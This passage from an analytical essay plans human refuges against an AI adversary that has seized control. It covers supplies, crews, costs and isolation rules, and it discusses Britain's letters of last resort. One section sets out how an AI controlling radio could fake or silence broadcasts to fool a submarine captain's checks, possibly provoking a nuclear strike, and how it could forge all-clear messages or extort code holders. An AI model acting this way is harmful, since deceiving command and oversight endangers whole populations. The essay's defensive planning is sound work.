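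A million people would still not form an industrial civilisation. New Zealand has five times as many and imports most of its complex machines. But it would have a huge head start, and Turchin and Green think that if only New Zealand survived, its people could repopulate the Earth within several centuries without losing their knowledge.

### Whether separate groups could combine

Turchin and Green suggest that the crews of several submarines could combine. Ten mixed crews, each with 140 men and 15 women, would have a combined Ne of 542, enough to meet the long-term rule. If each woman had five children, the second generation would number 750.

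The groups wouldn't have to live together to share genes. Conservation biologists often use a rule that one newcomer per generation who has children is enough to stop small populations drifting too far apart genetically. A single voyage every 25 years could do that. The groups would need more frequent contact to share labour and skills, such as a midwife's. Hanson thought humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered and couldn't come together.

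Submarine crews are the only groups in the four settings that could easily cross an ocean. Suppose an Ohio-class crew joined the people of Tristan. The island would gain mechanics, medics and 15 young women, and the crew would have neighbours who knew how to farm and fish. The combined group would have two men for every woman, compared with more than nine on the boat. But the islanders would need about eight more hectares of potatoes to feed 155 extra people, and the crew might arrive months before the next harvest. The islanders might also object to 140 strange men coming ashore, but they could not stop them.

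Groups could also infect each other when they met, as Turchin and Green warn, and a boat that had already visited other survivors would pose the greatest risk of infection.

The groups would first have to find one another. Crews without an agreed meeting place (see the next section) would have to search likely islands or call by radio, which could reveal them to an adversary. If they did gather into a settlement of several thousand people, a pursuing adversary could find it more easily than a village of 200, because it would have far more fields, smoke and boats. An indifferent adversary might also begin to see a settlement of that size as a threat.

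## Preparing an existing site to serve as a refuge

The operator of a submarine, station or mine, or the council of an island, could prepare for a loss of control in seven steps: choose the kind of adversary to prepare for, find the binding constraint, add stock or spares, adjust who is there, agree when to isolate, agree when to end the isolation, and rehearse the plan. The choice of adversary comes first because a measure that helps against one kind can be fatal against another.

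Turchin and Green suggest painting a retired submarine yellow and having it send out a constant sound signal, so that nobody sinks it by mistake in a war. The signal would do no harm once an adversary had failed, but a pursuing adversary could follow it to the submarine. Turchin and Green therefore want the crew to be able to switch it off.

A submarine crew can't outlast an indifferent adversary, so its navy would do best to prepare for one that pursues survivors or one that fails within months. A polar station can't hide its heat, but its crew could wait two or three years for an adversary to fail. People at a mine could do the same if they had more food. Only islanders who farm could live alongside an indifferent adversary permanently. A site's plan would show whether its operator had prepared for the wrong adversary. For instance, a mine might have three years of food but nowhere for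 its people to go in the fourth year.

### Stocks and spares

To find the binding constraint, somebody has to count what is actually on the shelves, because order lists don't show what has spoiled.

| Setting | What probably runs out first | What to add first | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | Food | Food in an empty missile tube | The boat sails with fewer days of food than planned |
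| Polar station | Fuel or food, depending on how much of the station the crew heats | A plan for moving into the smallest building, then food | The emergency generator won't start |
| Farming island | Medicines, then diesel | Medicines, hand tools, nets | Tablets expire and nobody replaces them |
| Mine | Food | A year's food, by road or ship | Managers cut the order to save money |

Spare parts are easy to underestimate. Suppose a pump fails once every two years on average, and a crew wants to last four years. It should expect two failures, but with two spares it would still have a 32% chance of running out. If the site has 20 such machines, each needing a different part, the crew needs far more than the average number:

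| Spares for each machine | Chance of running out for one machine | Chance of running out for at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 9% |

Standardising would help, because 20 identical pumps could share one stock of parts.

Turchin and Green also list what survivors would need after leaving a submarine, including seeds, knives, fishing nets, hunting rifles, radiation meters and printed books on farming. They suggest keeping more supplies in caches on the seabed. These would be hard for looters to reach, but the crew would need equipment to recover them.

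### Who is on site

At least two people should be able to do each essential job, since one might be ill or on leave when the catastrophe comes. A site fails this requirement if a list of its essential jobs has fewer than two names beside any of them.

For a submarine refuge, Turchin and Green propose a few older experts, such as the commander and reactor specialists, and a larger group of young men and women who serve for a limited time. They would also raise the share of women on submarines already in service to half, for reasons given in the previous section. A polar station could replace one or two scientists with a second doctor and another mechanic, though it would then do less research. On Tristan da Cunha, older residents could teach schoolchildren to spin wool and plough with oxen. A mine needs a list of who would stay and who would fly home, because its food would last longer with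 fewer people.

### What the submarine options would cost

In 2017 Turchin and Green estimated the cost of several ways to turn submarines into refuges:

| Option | People | Time without the surface | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mission for 1 to 10 serving submarines | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1 million to $100 million |
| One retired submarine, converted | 100 to 300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
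| One new submarine, designed as a refuge | 200 to 500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| About ten new refuge submarines | 2,000 to 5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same fleet, each with its own island | 2,000 to 5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

These figures are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. One new refuge submarine costs $2 billion, but ten cost $100 billion, or $10 billion each. The six months given for a converted submarine is also much less than the estimated five years of food that its missile tubes could hold.

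The $2 billion estimate looks far too low. Turchin and Green price a Columbia-class boat, the American navy's next missile submarine, at $6 billion. By the mid-2020s the navy's estimates averaged about $10 billion a boat, with more than $15 billion for the first, including design work. Britain's four Vanguard-class boats cost about £6 billion each in 2024 prices. A refuge wouldn't need missiles or the quietest machinery, but Turchin and Green want a titanium hull and a second reactor, which would be expensive.

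The $1 billion estimate for converting a submarine is more believable. In the 2000s, the US Navy converted four submarines to carry cruise missiles for roughly $700 million to $1 billion each, including new reactor fuel. With inflation, the same work would now cost well over $1 billion.

None of these prices seems to include decades of crew and maintenance costs. Turchin and Green report that the United States planned to spend $100 billion on new missile submarines over ten years and another $200 billion maintaining them. If maintaining a refuge also cost twice as much as preparing it, a $1 billion conversion would cost $3 billion over its life.

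The extra mission looks like the best value, because the navy already pays for the boat, the crew and the reactor. Even $100 million spread over ten submarines would be $10 million each, about a thousandth of the price of a new Columbia. That would pay for seeds, tools, books and training, but it wouldn't let a crew stay under water much longer than it can now. Turchin and Green warn that an entirely new submarine would take 10 to 30 years to plan and build, and that new dangers might make it obsolete by then.

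### Pairing a submarine with an island

A submarine protects people well but only for a short time, so Turchin and Green propose giving each refuge submarine its own "port island", with docks, stores and enough fertile land to feed people for a long time. The crew would stay under water during the worst of the catastrophe and land once the surface was safe. The submarine could then supply the settlement with electricity, carry people to other survivors, and shelter everyone again if conditions got worse.

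One paper proposes using an uninhabited island far from civilisation, and mentions Kerguelen, South Georgia, and islands in the Pacific and off Alaska. A later paper by the same authors adds that Simushir, a volcanic island in Russia's Kurils, has an abandoned Soviet submarine base.

A submarine reactor could easily power a settlement, since a missile submarine can generate several megawatts and McMurdo needs only one or two. But the crew would need a sheltered berth about 12 metres deep, a cable to the shore and equipment to convert the current. They would also need enough trained reactor operators, and would have to train replacements as the operators aged.

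The port accounts for much of the cost, but the crew could do without one. If 155 people each eat 2 kg a day, they need about 113 tonnes of food a year, which would fit in six or seven shipping containers. At $5 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost less than $600,000, plus the cost of the ship to deliver it. The crew could land in inflatable boats and live on the stores until their first harvest. They would lose the reactor's electricity but gain time to learn to farm, which is what they lack most.

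Rats, damp or passing sailors might ruin a cache without anyone noticing, so somebody would have to inspect it every few years. The crew should also know of a second cache in case the first is ruined.

Several crews could meet on the same island in a fixed week each year, so that nobody had to call by radio. However, an adversary that captured one crew could wait there for the others. Each crew could lower this risk by watching the island from a distance for several days before landing.

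### When to isolate

A group that waits for certainty will probably isolate too late, but if it reacts to every fault, it will soon stop taking alarms seriously. How readily it should isolate depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do.

| Setting | A possible rule | Cost of a false alarm | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | Leave the assigned area if several separate sources go silent or contradict each other | A gap in nuclear deterrence | The boat returns to port as usual |
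| Polar station | Refuse arrivals and disconnect the generators from the network | A lost research season | The crew lets in a flight because friends are aboard |
| Island | Keep visitors offshore for two weeks | Late supplies and lost exports | Someone rows out to trade |
| Mine | Stop shift changes | Lost production | Managers wait for permission from a head office that no longer answers |

Suppose each of three radio sources goes off the air for harmless reasons on one day in 100. If the sources are independent, all three will be silent together about once in 2,700 years. If they share a power supply that causes all their failures, all three will be silent about once every 100 days. A crew should therefore count stations that depend on the same system as one source.

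The people on site also need the authority to decide for themselves when to isolate. If they must wait for an order from headquarters, an adversary can keep them from isolating by cutting the link or sending reassuring messages.

### Britain's letters of last resort

The British navy already has a procedure for a submarine crew that can't tell whether its government still exists. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each missile submarine (Il Post, *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare*, 2026). The captain may open the letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to make nuclear decisions in their place. Each letter stays in a safe inside another safe, and nobody has ever had to open one. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

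Scholars think there are four main options: retaliate, don't retaliate, place the boat under an ally's command, or let the captain decide. The government keeps the real list secret. *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office admitted having information about the options but refused to release it.

Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* that a submarine captain must first complete a long, exhaustive process with many stages. The details are secret, but journalists have reported some of them. According to TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew listens for the navy and the defence ministry by several methods, then for new editions of *Today*, the morning news programme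 on BBC Radio 4. If all these fail, the captain waits for a set period, rumoured to be a few days. The crew can't ask what has happened because a transmission could reveal the boat's position (Arms Control Wonk, 2007).

Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) calls the part about the radio programme probably untrue, given how many other sensors a submarine has. But Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. Under a 1983 government document, captains were to open a first letter, from the head of the fleet, after clear evidence of a nuclear attack or four hours without any British naval broadcasts.

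The BBC ended Radio 4's long-wave broadcasts on 27 June 2026, according to WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026). If the navy used them as one of its checks, it has had to change that check. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) includes a guess that the crews now use satellite internet. That would be a poor substitute, because an ordinary internet connection requires the boat to transmit. Someone could also send a false news page to just one submarine, whereas thousands of listeners might notice a false Radio 4 broadcast.

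### If an AI controlled the radio

The reported checks test whether radio broadcasts and naval signals have stopped. An AI that controlled both could stop them or keep them going, whichever suited its purpose.

| Check | If the AI stops the transmissions | If the AI imitates them |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and ministry radio | The captain suspects that the government has gone | The check passes if the AI has the routine codes |
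| Radio 4 | The same | The check passes if synthetic presenters read plausible news |
| Waiting a few days | The silence continues | The captain has no reason to start waiting |
| Two-officer check of a firing order | There is no order to check | A forgery fails unless the AI has both sets of codes |

The check on firing orders is by far the strongest. Gower explains that two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the order and decode it with two separate sets of codes. These must match the sets that two other officers used in the prime minister's presence. An AI that controlled only the transmitters couldn't produce such an order, though it might if it stole or extorted both sets of codes.

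But silence could cause a nuclear strike. British submarines can launch without an unlocking code from shore, and Gower infers that they sail with everything needed to do so. If an AI silenced every source the captain checks, and the captain completed the checks and found an order to retaliate, the crew might attack a country that had done nothing. The secret parts of the process may guard against this.

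An order to join an ally could also be dangerous, because the captain would have to contact American or Australian commanders and the same AI might answer in their place.

The hardest case is one where the government still exists but no longer controls events. Real presenters would read the news and real officers would send orders, perhaps without knowing that an AI was directing them. The captain's checks would all pass, because they test only whether a government exists. For this case, a refuge would need a separate sealed instruction that lets the captain doubt an order even if it carries the right codes.

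Navies would find that very hard to accept. In a reply to Gower, the retired commander Rob Forsyth wrote that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a serious gap in the country's security. A crew's willingness to question orders might keep it from acting on a false message, but it also makes a deterrent less certain.

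### When to come out

A group in a refuge has to keep listening to the outside world to learn that the danger is over. It can do this fairly safely with a simple receiver that isn't connected to any computer, since a voice from a loudspeaker can't carry a virus. But the group could still be deceived, so it has to decide whether to believe what it hears.

Codes on paper would help the group check who sent a message. Before the catastrophe, the group and a trusted person outside the refuge would each take a copy of a list of random words, one for each week. A message would count only if it included that week's word. An AI couldn't work out the word from earlier messages, but it might photograph the list or threaten the person who had it. In case of threats, the list should also include words that mean "someone is forcing me to send this".

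Suppose a crew thinks there is an even chance that people are back in control. If people are in control, there is an 80% chance they will send an all-clear. If an AI is in control, there is a 90% chance it will send a false one, but only a 5% chance it will send one with the right word.

| Message received | Chance that people are in control |
|---|---|
| All-clear without the word | 47% |
| All-clear with the word | 94% |

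The first figure assumes that rescuers had no code word to send. An uncoded message would then be worthless, and in this example it would make the crew slightly more suspicious. Repeating a coded message wouldn't help much, because an AI that had stolen the list could repeat it too. A code word from a second list, kept by a different person in a different place, would be better evidence.

Meeting people in person avoids the risk of forged voices. A submarine could send two people ashore at night to a place agreed beforehand, and a mine could send a truck to the nearest settlement. The messengers shouldn't know where the group would move if they failed to return. When they come back, they should isolate for a couple of weeks in case they have caught a disease. Someone the crew knows could still be mistaken or lying under threat, but the messengers can also look for themselves, and a busy harbour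 would be much harder for an AI to fake than a broadcast.

People who wait for a fixed time need no messages. If the danger has a 10% chance of ending each month, the chance that it will be over is 34% after four months, 72% after a year and 92% after two years. A submarine with six months of food could wait only about four months if it kept two months' supply for finding somewhere to land. A polar crew should plan to leave in summer, and people at an Arctic mine while the lakes are frozen. Islanders can stay where they are, so they only have to decide when to let ships in again.

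An adversary that knew when the group planned to leave the refuge could be waiting for it. The group could choose the date by rolling dice after it had isolated, so that no file contained it. Signs of failure would be people slipping away early, or the group repeatedly agreeing to stay a little longer after the date had passed and using up its reserve food.

### Rehearsals

Crews of British missile submarines already practise receiving orders. Gower describes frequent drills that use dummy messages with their own codes, so that nobody can mistake them for real ones. Some drills end when the crew has authenticated the message, while others continue to a simulated launch. An independent team analyses every patrol. Refuges could copy these practices and add forged messages for the crew to catch. Even if a crew caught all 20 forgeries in a series of drills, the true rate at which it misses them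 could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Each site could also test its own weak point. A polar crew could spend a week in its emergency building, a mine could go a month without food deliveries, islanders could harvest a field without diesel, and a submarine crew could spend a week on half rations. These tests would reveal problems such as burst pipes, missing tools, or people who give up within days. Turchin and Green go further and suggest practising the rebuilding of civilisation on an island, because little is known about what it requires.

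### Duties, laws and consent

A navy would object to almost anything that weakened deterrence, including giving a captain permission to doubt a correctly coded order. Storing books and seeds aboard wouldn't weaken it. Britain has kept a missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969, usually just one, so removing its missiles or sending it to an island would leave the country without a nuclear force at sea. Britain also has little money to spare. *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning* (Case, 2026) reports that nuclear forces will take 20 to 25% of the country's defence budget in the coming years, compared with about 8% in the United States and 13% in France.

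Turchin and Green propose avoiding this conflict by removing the weapons and secret equipment from a retired boat, recruiting an international crew and perhaps sailing it under the United Nations flag. The navy would still have to let foreigners operate one of its reactors.

The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty requires countries to assess the effects of new activities in advance. If they expect more than a minor or temporary effect, they must publish a draft assessment for other members to examine. Large new fuel tanks might well fall under this rule. The protocol also restricts non-native plants and animals, so a station couldn't keep goats as a reserve food supply. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten human life, which would cover a starving crew that hunted seals but not an operator preparing years ahead. The protocol doesn't apply to Kerguelen or South Georgia,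 which are farther north, but both have their own strict conservation rules.

The residents of an inhabited island should decide whether and how it is prepared as a refuge. They might welcome medicines, tools and a spare generator, which would also be useful whenever a supply ship is late. But they might reasonably refuse to let the island become a landing place for a nuclear submarine, since it could attract an attack and its crew could outnumber the island's working adults. Britain set a bad precedent between 1968 and 1973, when it removed the people of the Chagos Islands to make way for an American base. Turchin and Green note that New Zealanders have grown resentful of rich foreigners buying refuges there.

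Uncontacted peoples can't give informed consent, because the contact needed to ask them could infect them. The only acceptable preparation is to protect their land and leave them alone, so no plan should put a cache, a sensor or a landing place there. An outbreak of disease or the sudden move of a village would suggest that this protection had failed.

### The record that preparation leaves

Preparing a site openly lets islanders consent and treaty members object, but it also helps an adversary find it. Budgets, permits and delivery notes would show which sites had extra food. Turchin and Green's published papers already name Kerguelen and South Georgia, so an AI searching for a submarine's landing place could start there.

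Operators could announce that they were preparing but keep the details most useful to an adversary, such as code words, meeting places and the locations of caches, only on paper. A ship's navigation records might still reveal a cache. Measures that also have an ordinary purpose would be safer. McMurdo already stores fuel in case a tanker can't get through, and a mine might keep a year's food in case its road closes. An adversary that read the orders for these supplies would learn how long the people could last, but not that anyone had planned to hide.
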